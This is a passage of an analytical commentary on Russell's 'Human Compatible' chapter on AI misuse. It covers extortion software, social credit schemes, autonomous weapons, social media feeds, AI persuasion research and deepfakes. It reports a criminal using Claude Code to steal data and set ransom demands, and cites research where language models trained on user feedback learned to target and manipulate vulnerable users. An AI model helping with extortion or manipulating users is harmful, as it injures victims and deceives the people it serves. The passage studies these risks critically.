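Delilah was much cruder than the program Russell describes, because it collected material for human blackmailers and did not blackmail anyone itself. Russell's source, the Gartner analyst Avivah Litan, wrote in *Have you met Delilah?* (2016) that the software collected information about a victim's family and workplace and could film the victim through a webcam. Its users wanted to force employees to steal data from their employers, so it fits Russell's remark about espionage better than his remark about money. It needed "a high level of human involvement" to pick out people worth extorting,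 and criminals who lacked the skill to manipulate victims could hire someone who had it. It also froze victims' screens, sometimes for more than ten seconds. The Register's *Extortion trojan watches until crims find you doing something dodgy* (2016) also stressed how much the criminals had to do themselves. Both accounts are based on information from one Israeli company, Diskin Advanced Technologies, and neither mentions any learning by the software.

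### AI-assisted extortion in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 a language model could find compromising secrets in private messages, a task that Delilah had left to people. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested several models on half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. With no human help, one model correctly worked out that a married man was having an affair with a colleague. The clues were spread over many messages, so a keyword search would probably have missed them.

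Only one model found the affair reliably, and running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars. If the search cost 3,000 dollars and turned up one usable secret among 150 people, a blackmailer would have to get more than that from one person to make a profit. At a hundredth of the price, anything more than 30 dollars would be enough. Carlini and colleagues expected prices to keep falling, and noted that a small model already found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the cost.

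Mistakes also matter less to a criminal than to a police force that has to justify its searches. Carlini and colleagues note that if a tenth of a criminal's attempts fail because the model produced false information, the criminal earns a tenth less.

A real case followed within months. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data, rather than locking the victims' files and selling back access as ordinary ransomware does. Claude helped with the break-ins, sorted the stolen records and studied each victim's finances to decide how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher.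 The ransom notes quoted the victim's own figures and included threats based on its industry's regulations. Claude also planned several ways to make money from each theft, including extorting individuals whose details were in the files. Anthropic banned the accounts.

This is recognizably the crime Russell predicted, since a machine read private material, chose the threat and decided how much to demand. But a person directed the campaign, and Anthropic doesn't report that anyone paid or that the system learned from payments. It didn't need to learn that way, because a model trained on a large part of the world's writing can already read a balance sheet and write a frightening letter. Russell expected a specialized system that would improve with practice, but the criminal used a general-purpose product meant for programmers.

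The victims also differed. Russell's blackmailer looks for misdeeds, so people might expect good behavior to keep them safe. The criminal in 2025 needed only records that an organization was supposed to keep private, so good behavior could not protect a patient whose medical file was in a stolen database.

Blackmailing people over what they do in private is also partly automated. Ars Technica's *Sextortion with a twist* (2025) describes freely available spyware that detects when someone is looking at pornography, takes a screenshot and photographs the person through the webcam. The security company Proofpoint saw a large increase in its use between May and August 2025, according to ITPro's *Cybersecurity experts issue urgent warning amid surge in Stealerium malware attacks*. Recognizing a pornographic website doesn't take advanced AI, so this kind of blackmail could spread without it.

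Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reported that these included breaches linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money. It also reported the finding that AI has removed the skill advantage that government hackers had over lone criminals. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common AI-assisted extortion is. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gave a much broader figure in October 2026. But a link to AI could mean anything from translating a ransom note to running the whole attack, so the figure is little help in estimating how many criminals automate the extortion itself.

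### The official's argument

A government can openly reward and punish people for how they behave instead of blackmailing them in secret. Russell says such a system treats people "as reinforcement learning algorithms" and trains them to pursue whatever objective the state has set (p. 106).

He thinks the idea will tempt governments that treat society as an engineering problem, and he sets out how an official might argue for it. Life would be better if everyone behaved well, was patriotic and contributed to the country's progress. Technology can measure each person's behavior, attitudes and contributions. Therefore everyone will be better off if the state monitors people and rewards or punishes them accordingly.

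Most people would accept at least part of the first premise, and the technology is improving. But the conclusion also requires the measurements to capture what the official cares about, and to keep doing so once people know they are scored on them. Russell has three objections.

Russell objects to behavior scores partly because of the psychological harm they could do. People may behave well in public while living in misery, and he thinks kindness would lose its meaning. Visiting a sick friend in hospital would have no more moral or emotional value than stopping at a red light, because both the visitor and the friend would know that it earned points.

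Suppose a patient has 100 acquaintances, of whom 20 care about her. Before there is a score, only those 20 visit, so a visit is proof of affection. Then the state offers points for visiting, and 40 of the other 80 come too. Now only 20 of the 60 visitors care about her, so she can be only one-third sure that any one of them does, even though her 20 friends have not changed.

Some evidence from outside politics suggests that payments and penalties can change what an act means to people. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centers in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, and they kept doing so after the centers dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had been punctual out of consideration for the staff, and started to treat lateness as a service they were paying for.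 The fine applied only to lateness, not to a person's whole life, but it affected behavior in the way Russell fears behavior scores would.

### A score for visiting the sick

Russell next objects that a measure becomes unreliable once people are rewarded or punished based on it, which is known as Goodhart's law. He gives the example of American college rankings. Good teachers and researchers may once have tended to earn more, so the *US News & World Report* rankings used salaries as a measure of faculty quality. Colleges then raised salaries to improve their rankings, which cost students money and made salaries an increasingly poor measure of faculty quality.

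Russell regards this as the same mistake as in the standard model of AI, with people in place of the machine. The state assumes that its written objective is its real one, and its citizens pursue the written objective.

His hospital visit can be turned into a small calculation. Suppose Harriet has 10 hours a month to spend on a sick friend, and each visit takes an hour of travel. If she makes $n$ visits and stays $h$ hours each time, then

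$$n(1+h)=10.$$

Let the friend's benefit be $n\sqrt{h}$, so that a visit four times as long does twice as much good. Left to herself, Harriet chooses what is best for her friend, which is five one-hour visits, with a benefit of $5\times 1=5$.

The state now gives points for each visit, which it detects from the location of her phone. If the points from one visit are worth 0.75 to Harriet on the same scale, she maximizes

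$$n\left(\sqrt{h}+0.75\right).$$

Harriet's best choice is to make eight 15-minute visits, since $8\times 1.25=10$. Official statistics show 60% more visits, but her friend's benefit falls by 20%, to $8\times 0.5=4$, and the two see each other for two hours a month instead of five. Harriet still cares about her friend, but she now spends her time where it counts toward her score.

The state could measure the length of visits instead, but Harriet could then spend the visit looking at her phone. It could ask the friend to rate each visit, but a kind friend would give full marks to everyone. Each correction requires more intrusive monitoring and still leaves something out.

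The score could still increase total care in a town full of lonely patients. A stranger who stays for 15 minutes to collect points may bring 0.5 units of benefit to a patient who had no visitors, and two such strangers would make up for the loss to Harriet's friend. But there would be no gain if patients get nothing from visitors who have come for the points. A good official would also have to know which patients were lonely, which the number of visits doesn't show.

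Russell's last objection is that a successful society may need many kinds of people, each contributing in their own way, but a score measures them all by the same standard. If people earn points for volunteering in a park but none for looking after an elderly parent at home, everyone has an incentive to choose the park. A critic of the government may be doing the country a service but will lose points for lack of patriotism. Under Russell's own proposal, by contrast, the machine would predict what each person wants without deciding what a good citizen is.

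Russell isn't objecting to law in general. Every society rewards and punishes behavior. Courts fine dangerous drivers, for example, and banks charge unreliable borrowers more. But a behavior score covers more than a traffic law, which forbids only particular acts and lets people contest the charge. A score that includes attitudes and contributions leaves little private, and a penalty in one area can affect every other part of a person's life.

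### Social credit in China

Russell doesn't name a country on these pages, but many readers in 2019 would have thought of China's social credit system, which the Chinese government published a plan for in 2014. The term covers several systems with different owners and purposes, and many of them deal mainly with companies that break regulations or fail to pay their debts. There is no single national score that rises or falls with everything a citizen does, though Western news reports often described one.

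Of China's social credit schemes, a court list in operation since 2013 has the clearest effect on individuals. It names people who have ignored judgments against them, usually by failing to pay money they owe. They can't buy plane tickets or travel on high-speed trains until they comply. The Associated Press reported in February 2019 that the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets, though one person may have made several. The list can be harsh, but it punishes something specific that a court has already ruled on. Goodhart's law is also less of a problem here, because people usually get off the list by paying the debt, which is what the court wanted.

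Some cities came closer to Russell's picture. In Rongcheng, on China's east coast, adult residents started with 1,000 points, lost five for a traffic ticket and could gain points for good works, the journalist Simina Mistreanu reported in *Foreign Policy* in 2018. Local officials decided what counted, and much of the information came from ordinary government records. The system involved little of the machine understanding that Russell had in mind. In December 2020 the central government told local authorities that they needed a legal basis for the information they recorded and the penalties they imposed.

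*Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards* (2019), by Severin Engelmann and colleagues, examined 194,829 records on Beijing's social credit website and 942 reports on the national one. Entries on misconduct usually explained what the person had done and what the punishment was, while entries on good conduct were much vaguer. Vague rewards are a poor way to train a reinforcement learner, which has to link a reward to the behavior that earned it. The difference suggests that the system was built mostly to deter particular offenses.

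Chinese citizens seem to like social credit systems much more than Russell would expect. In a 2018 survey of 2,209 internet users by the political scientist Genia Kostka, 80% approved of the systems and only 1% disapproved. Approval was highest among older, richer and better-educated people and those in cities. Many saw the systems as a source of benefits and a way to make others deal honestly. Most respondents who used a system were in a commercial one, such as Sesame Credit, which offers perks like waived deposits.

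The survey is weak evidence that people are content to live under a behavior score, since few respondents knew they were in a government system. Some may also have hesitated to criticize a state policy in a questionnaire. Kostka, Xu Xu and Xun Cao later tested how much approval depends on what people know, in an experiment with college students in three Chinese regions, published in 2022. Students who read about the system's potential for repression supported it less, while those who read about its role in keeping order did not support it more. The students' approval therefore already reflected the official case for the system.

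China's most coercive use of behavioral data has been in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, and it hasn't involved a public score. In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined an app that police used there. The app was connected to a database that flagged people for investigation over things such as using too much electricity or leaving by the back door, and officials sent some of those it flagged to detention camps. People who don't know what raises suspicion can only avoid doing anything unusual. This is closer to the fear the Stasi relied on than to Russell's image of citizens collecting points.

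The evidence from China therefore gives limited support to Russell's three objections. The courts' list is too narrow to test them, and the city scores were too crude and had too few consequences for most residents. The objections apply to a complete system like the one the official in the book wants, which no government has yet built. The European Union nevertheless banned social scoring in its AI Act.

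### Weapons that don't need soldiers

Rewards and penalties have little effect on people who are prepared to lose everything, and a government may turn to force against them. Pages 110 to 113 of *Human Compatible* are about lethal autonomous weapons, which the United Nations defines as weapons that "locate, select, and eliminate human targets without human intervention."

Russell complains that newspapers illustrate articles about autonomous weapons with pictures from the *Terminator* films, as though the danger were an evil robot bent on taking over the world. Even the German government, he writes, had included self-awareness in its definition of autonomy. A treaty using that definition would not ban any weapon that can currently be built. By autonomy, Russell means something like that of a chess program, which is given the goal of winning and selects which pieces to take without human direction.

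Weapons with that much autonomy already existed in 2019. The Israeli Harop has a ten-foot wingspan and a fifty-pound warhead. It can circle an area for up to six hours, looking for anything that matches a description such as "looks like a tank", and then destroy it. Russell thought engineers could soon build a small version for killing people by combining miniature drones and cameras with facial recognition software. He had heard that the Swiss defense department had built and tested one. In 2016 the US Air Force had released 103 very small drones from three fighter jets, and the drones coordinated their flight among themselves.

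Russell's main argument about autonomous weapons is that they are *scalable*. Computer scientists use the word for a process that can grow enormously if its owner buys more machines, without hiring people at the same rate. Google, for example, answers about five billion searches a day without employing millions of people. Each rifle needs a soldier and each remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, so an army needs about 10,000 trained people to use 10,000 of either at once. A small team can launch 10,000 weapons that choose their own targets.

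Russell therefore counts autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction, with some advantages for an attacker over existing ones. Unlike a nuclear bomb, small drones leave intact a city that the attacker may want to occupy. They can also kill selectively, for example everyone who might resist an occupation, or the members of an ethnic or religious group if the software can recognize them by sight. Drone attacks can grow from a hundred deaths to a thousand and then to a hundred thousand without crossing a clear line, whereas any use of a nuclear weapon would be a catastrophe that the world has avoided since 1945. The owner may not have to attack, because the threat is enough to terrorize people.

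Russell's argument about autonomous weapons is more convincing about oppression than about war. An enemy army has defenses and can build the same weapons, so the number of weapons alone may not decide the outcome, but protesters have no such protection. A government that orders its soldiers to shoot at a crowd also has to worry that they will refuse. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed forces waiting in the city did not fire. The Stasi had plenty of information about the opposition by then, but the regime lacked people willing to act on it. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for such people.

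Supporters of these weapons argue that they keep soldiers out of danger and could hit their targets more precisely than a frightened person with a gun. That precision could save civilian lives in a war between armies. But it doesn't protect civilians when they are the targets, and a government hunting its opponents would want a weapon that reliably picks out individuals.

### The talks in Geneva

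Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In 2019, Russell thought the talks might lead to a ban, but he noted that the United States, China and Russia, and to some extent Israel and the United Kingdom, were competing to develop the weapons.

The most recent round of UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start that year, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting them. The delegates agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and did not commit to making it binding. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's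 *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

The procedure favored the opponents because the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, still called the result a "significant achievement". Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking anything stronger. They also said that armed drones had already attacked targets on their own in a few conflicts, though ABC News reported no widespread use. Two more years of talks will give armies time to use such weapons more widely, and a ban is harder to agree on once armies depend on a weapon.

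Even a binding agreement in Geneva might not cover governments' use of autonomous weapons at home, which Russell's argument makes the most worrying use. The convention applies to armed conflict and excludes riots and other internal disturbances. If a new protocol restricted only how armies use autonomous weapons in war, a government could still buy them for its police. To prevent that, countries would have to agree not to make or own them, or pass laws that bind their own security forces.

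## Control through information: feeds, tailored messages and fabricated evidence

On pages 105 and 106 of *Human Compatible*, Russell describes how people's behavior can be controlled by changing what they see and read, so that they believe different things and make different decisions. This method is subtler than threats and rewards, which change what people do but not their opinions. He acknowledges that advertisers and propagandists have used it for centuries. In his view, AI adds realistic fake video and audio, large numbers of false accounts, and software that adapts each message to one reader and learns from the response.

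Russell also blames political damage on the software that selects posts on social media. By his account, the software's objective was clicks and the damage was a side effect, so this isn't a clear case of misuse. He uses the example twice, on pages 8 and 9 as a warning about fixed objectives and on page 105 as a method of control.

### The argument about clicks

A social media feed is the stream of posts a site shows a user, usually in an order chosen by software. Russell writes that such software typically maximizes click-through, the probability that the user clicks on what it presents. He argues that changing users so that they become more predictable works better than the obvious method of showing them things they like. He thinks people with extreme political views click more predictably, so the software would push users toward the extremes.

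Suppose Harriet has moderate views and clicks on half of the posts in a varied feed, while a committed partisan clicks on 90% of the posts from her own side. Twenty visits to a one-sided feed would turn Harriet into a partisan, but they bore her, and until she changes she clicks on only 40% of the posts. With one post per visit, a varied feed earns $0.5T$ clicks over $T$ visits, and a one-sided feed earns

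$$0.4\times 20+0.9\,(T-20)=0.9T-10.$$

The one-sided feed earns more once $T$ is above 25. Over 100 visits it earns 80 clicks instead of 50.

Software that maximizes only the chance of the next click will never start this strategy, because 40% is less than 50%. Software that maximizes total clicks could find it by trial and error, without any information about politics. Russell makes a similar distinction in a note on page 299. He writes that simple supervised learning, which predicts clicks from past examples, may not change users in this way unless the company also runs A/B tests, trying two versions of a feed and keeping the one that does better. Reinforcement learning will change them, he writes, if the software keeps track of the user's state or history.

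The argument also assumes that the most predictable users are political extremists. But someone who watches only gardening videos is just as predictable, and a site could get its clicks by making people more devoted to gardening. So Russell explains why feeds would narrow people's interests, but gives little reason for the narrowing to be political.

In the main text, Russell omits the conditions in the note and writes that the consequences include "the resurgence of fascism" and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. This combines the claims that feeds change people's opinions, that they do so by learning to shift preferences, and that the political effects were large.

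### Scott Alexander's review

In *Book Review* (2020), posted on his blog Slate Star Codex that January, Scott Alexander mostly praises *Human Compatible* but criticizes its chapter on misuse. Newspapers had predicted that deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of real people, would destroy the idea of truth. Alexander replied that deepfakes had existed for a couple of years with no consequences worse than teenagers making pornography. He couldn't see why a forged video should do more harm than a forged photograph or document, or an ordinary lie.

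On feeds, he cited a study that found no increase in support for right-wing populism among social media users, and research suggesting that YouTube's recommendations might even make viewers more moderate. He acknowledged that the first study was only correlational and that YouTube's older algorithms might have been worse.

Alexander also complained that only a careful reader of the chapter would see that Russell accepts most of the objections, and that others would simply be alarmed. For example, few people who read page 9 will look up the note on page 299. Alexander feared that researchers who joined in every panic about AI would lose their credibility before the serious danger arrived, though he also doubted that society punishes people for being wrong.

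The first commenter, Zack M. Davis, told him to take his unease seriously and gave another reason for honesty. If writers report the evidence that actually convinced them, readers can combine it with what else they know and decide for themselves. People replying to Davis soon turned to another of his examples, the cost of saving a life through charity.

Alexander and Davis were right that, on page 9, Russell presents a hypothesis as an established cause. But Alexander was too relaxed about deepfake pornography. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornography made without the subject's consent, which was already seriously harming the people in them.

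### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to test the effects of changing consenting users' feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment on more than 20,000 users of each platform. Some users, chosen at random, got a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual algorithm. Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

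Two other experiments in the same project gave Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. Neither reduced polarization, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025). Garcia concluded in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (2023) that the project showed the limits of using feed changes to reduce polarization. However, Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the researchers were comparing their new feeds with a version of the old one that was more restrictive than usual.

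An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests another reason for these results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran it without the company's help and reported it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed.

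People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of views about policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The views of people who switched in the other direction didn't change. Neither switch affected party allegiance or dislike of the opposing party (affective polarization).

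Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. If they had then gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. If Facebook's algorithm had influenced whom its users followed in the same way, turning it off for three months would have been too late to undo that influence. But the people who originally chose X's chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

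Other researchers have changed affective polarization. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate their warmth toward each party from 0 to 100 degrees. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that found posts on X expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes and moved them up or down in people's feeds. Showing people fewer such posts near the top for ten days reduced polarization by about 2.1 degrees.

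*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, which ran for six months around the 2024 US election. Stray works at Russell's center in Berkeley. The 9,386 participants received either their ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion and moved down insults and outrage, while another added news from reliable sources. On average, the new feeds reduced an index of polarization by a tiny amount, 0.027 standard deviations. This included a fall of 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, which reversed roughly two and a half years of growth, as the gap had been widening by about 0.6 degrees a year for decades. The feeds had no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

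These experiments are good evidence that feeds can change political opinions, at least on X. The changes were small, and they didn't occur on every platform or for every kind of opinion.

### Whether feeds learn to shift preferences

None of these experiments shows that the software learned to make people more predictable. The results on X fit a simpler explanation, in which the software predicts what people will respond to and changes them by accident. According to Gauthier and colleagues, posts in X's algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. If posts by activists get more responses than posts by newspapers, software that ranks by expected response will promote the activists' posts, even if its ranking ignores the effect on readers.

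A study of 715 American users of X, published in *PNAS* in 2026, found that the algorithm favors posts that make people angry, especially among Democrats (Bonk, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, 2026). This finding can be explained in the same way. Angry people write replies, and *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (24matins, 2026) reports that reactions, particularly replies, make these posts more visible.

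In controlled experiments, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that rewarding engagement and personalizing a ranking together increased polarization and the consumption of extreme content. This can happen without the software planning ahead, because the most committed users may click the most, which moves their favorite items up the ranking for similar users.

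One result from Stray and colleagues counts against the idea that feeds already hold people's attention as well as they can. Their alternative feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit, but on X, which an outside team had made less hostile, people spent 0.32 more minutes a day. However, the platforms' own software may have been maximizing something other than time, such as clicks.

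The evidence for Russell's mechanism comes from simulations. In 2022 Micah Carroll, Russell and two colleagues used simulated users to show that a recommendation system trained to maximize long-term engagement has an incentive to shift users' preferences and may do so. They also showed how designers could estimate such shifts before releasing the system and penalize them. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues then trained language models on ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally.

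So the incentive exists, and learning software can act on it. To show that a real feed has done so, researchers would need to know what the company trained its software to maximize, over how long a period, and how users' preferences changed as a result. Most of that information is available only to the companies.

### How large the political effects were

The experiments don't support anything close to the consequences listed on page 9. Seven weeks of X's algorithm didn't change party allegiance, so it is hard to hold feeds mainly responsible for the rise of extremist parties. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro also found in 2017 that polarization had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet and social media least.

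But experiments on individuals could miss a large part of the effect. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking systems which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. Suppose outrage brings a politician ten times as many readers as a policy proposal. The politician will post more outrage, and newspapers will report it to people who have never opened the app. An experiment that changes one person's feed can't detect this, because that person and the comparison group have the same politicians. Stray and colleagues likewise expect that their rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone.

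Small effects can also matter when a company has millions of users. In 2010 Facebook showed about 61 million Americans a message encouraging them to vote, and Robert Bond and colleagues estimated that it produced 340,000 additional votes. The message was harmless, but a company could misuse one like it by sending it only to supporters of the candidate it preferred. This would not require a feed algorithm that had learned to change people's preferences.

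The claim that feeds had large political effects is therefore unproven. Russell could reasonably have used feeds as an example of a system with a badly chosen objective, but he had no good evidence that they were a main cause of fascism's return.

### Tailored messages from language models

A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, but the system Russell describes on page 105 can tailor its own messages. It uses information about what a person reads, likes and probably knows to adapt each message for the greatest effect on that person without arousing disbelief. It then tracks whether they read the message, how long they spend on it and whether they follow the links, and uses these signals to make later messages more effective. With this system, somebody chooses the belief to promote, so a bad actor could use it directly.

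Language models have made such a system easy to build, and psychologists and political scientists have tested its parts. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants moved toward its side were 81% higher than when they debated a person who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no statistically clear advantage.

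This seems to support Russell, but the 81% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 161%. Larger studies have found much less benefit from tailoring. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) showed 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4, and those tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than the general ones.

Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2025) then ran a much bigger test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Personalization added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion. Conversation mattered much more, and was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Over a third of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

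The researchers also tried a version of the learning from feedback that Russell described. They used earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted several replies and sent the one that the second model scored highest. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. Russell was right that such systems could improve by learning from people's responses. But most of what the systems learned worked on people in general, so a propagandist may gain little from the detailed personal files described earlier in his chapter.

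The models persuaded people mainly by presenting many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive usually made those claims less accurate. With every method combined, the models changed opinions by about 16 percentage points, and roughly 30% of their factual claims were inaccurate.

Elections are harder to influence than opinions on obscure policies. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points.

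In all these experiments, researchers recruited the participants. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to a chatbot, and most would have little interest in doing so. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) took this into account and estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they thought ordinary methods were still much easier to use on a large scale. Getting voters to talk to a chatbot will become less of an obstacle as more people ask chatbots about politics on their own, because the company that runs a chatbot already has their attention.

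The same techniques can correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A ban on persuasive machines would also have prevented these conversations, so a sensible rule would have to depend on whether the machine's claims are true and who chose its goal.

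### Deepfakes and bot armies

Russell expected that making a deepfake would soon require little more than a verbal description of the event. His example is a cell phone video of "Senator X" taking a bribe from a cocaine dealer. He was right about the technology, since by 2025 consumer products could produce realistic video with speech from a short written request.

It is less clear whether fake video is more convincing than other lies. In a study of 5,750 Americans, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed some participants a deepfake of a politician in an invented scandal, while others heard it as audio or read about it. The video convinced more than 40% of its viewers that the scandal had happened, but it was no more convincing than the audio or the text. This supports Alexander's comparison with older kinds of forgery.

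A fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024 showed that fabricated video can convince someone who distrusts a written message. An employee of the engineering company Arup received an email asking for a secret transfer and suspected a trick. He then joined a video call with convincing fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and paid out about 25 million dollars. Video may add less to a bribery allegation against a politician because most people already know that politicians take bribes, whereas the employee was looking for proof of who was asking.

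Fakes also help people deny real evidence. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested what happens when politicians dismiss true reports of a scandal as misinformation. The politicians gained support when the report was in writing, but not when it was on video. People still trusted video enough for the excuse to fail, but better deepfakes may weaken that trust.

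A bot army is a large number of automated accounts that pretend to be people. Russell writes that bot armies can produce billions of comments and recommendations a day, making it hard for people to exchange truthful information. The best-known campaign with fake accounts, which Russia's Internet Research Agency ran during the 2016 American election, relied mostly on people rather than bots. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found that 1% of the Twitter users in their sample accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts. The posts mostly reached strong Republicans, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

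Language models have removed the need for staff to write the posts. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the main claims of several propaganda articles. About 24% agreed without having read an article, 47% after reading the original and 44% after reading a version written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. But a campaign that can produce many more posts still has to get people to read them, which was already the main difficulty in 2016.

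Bots can do damage without persuading anybody by argument. Russell's example is online marketplaces such as eBay, Taobao and Amazon, where buyers rely on ratings to decide whom to trust. A thousand false reviews can raise a dishonest seller's score even if no buyer reads them. Feeds could be manipulated in the same way. Replies make a post more visible on X, so a few thousand fake accounts could reply to a post until the software shows it to real people.

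### Preference change in chapter 9

Most of these methods change what people believe. A voter fooled by the fake video of Senator X still wants honest politicians but is mistaken about which ones are honest. Russell argues that the software behind feeds goes further and changes what people want. He returns to changes in preferences on pages 240 to 245.

Russell distinguishes preference update from preference change. In an update, Harriet learns more about what she already wanted, as when she tastes a fruit for the first time and finds that she loves it. A preference change is caused by something other than such evidence, in the extreme case a drug or brain surgery. Russell notes that many supporters of the Third Reich probably didn't start out wanting genocide.

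Russell sees two problems with preference change. The first is that it isn't clear whether to count the preferences Harriet has when she decides or the ones she will have afterward. Doctors face this problem because people often change their minds about medical treatment once they are seriously ill. The second is that there seems to be no rational reason to change one's own preferences. If Harriet prefers A to B, she has no reason to undergo an experience that will make her choose B.

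Russell illustrates this with the legend of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens even though their singing lured sailors onto the rocks. He had his crew plug their ears and tie him to the mast, and told them to ignore anything he said later. The crew served him by obeying his earlier preferences and refusing his later ones. But earlier preferences aren't always better. For example, a man who swore at twenty never to have children may be glad at forty that nobody held him to it.

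A machine might deliberately change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Any useful robot changes its owner's experiences, and experiences change preferences, so forbidding machines from influencing preferences at all would not work. Russell suggests that machines could instead learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about how their preferences may change. Many people would accept changes that came from traveling, meeting people with other moral traditions or thinking hard about life. Russell calls such processes preference-neutral, because nobody expects them to push a person in a particular direction. A feed that turned moderates into partisans would not be preference-neutral.

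Nudges are harder to classify. A nudge is a change in how an employer or government presents a choice, such as enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. People remain free to choose, but whoever designs the nudge has decided what a better life is. Russell would prefer tools that show people the long-term consequences of their choices and help them act on the preferences they already have.

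Russell admits that understanding how preferences form would tempt people to improve them, for example by making everyone more altruistic and less envious or sadistic. He mentions education and social reform as possible methods and asks whether machines should help. He answers that "we should proceed with extreme caution." The temptation is especially strong for him because cruel preferences cause trouble for any machine that tries to satisfy everyone's preferences. But a government could use the same methods to make its citizens obedient.

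### Which influences an assistance game allows

An assistance game removes some of the incentives behind a manipulative feed. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, discusses a system that is rewarded for how much people use it and might learn to create problems that only it can solve. Its example is an email assistant that makes people anxious about offending their friends, so that they rely on it more. In an assistance game, the machine gains nothing from usage as such, and deceiving the user would distort its own evidence about what the user wants.

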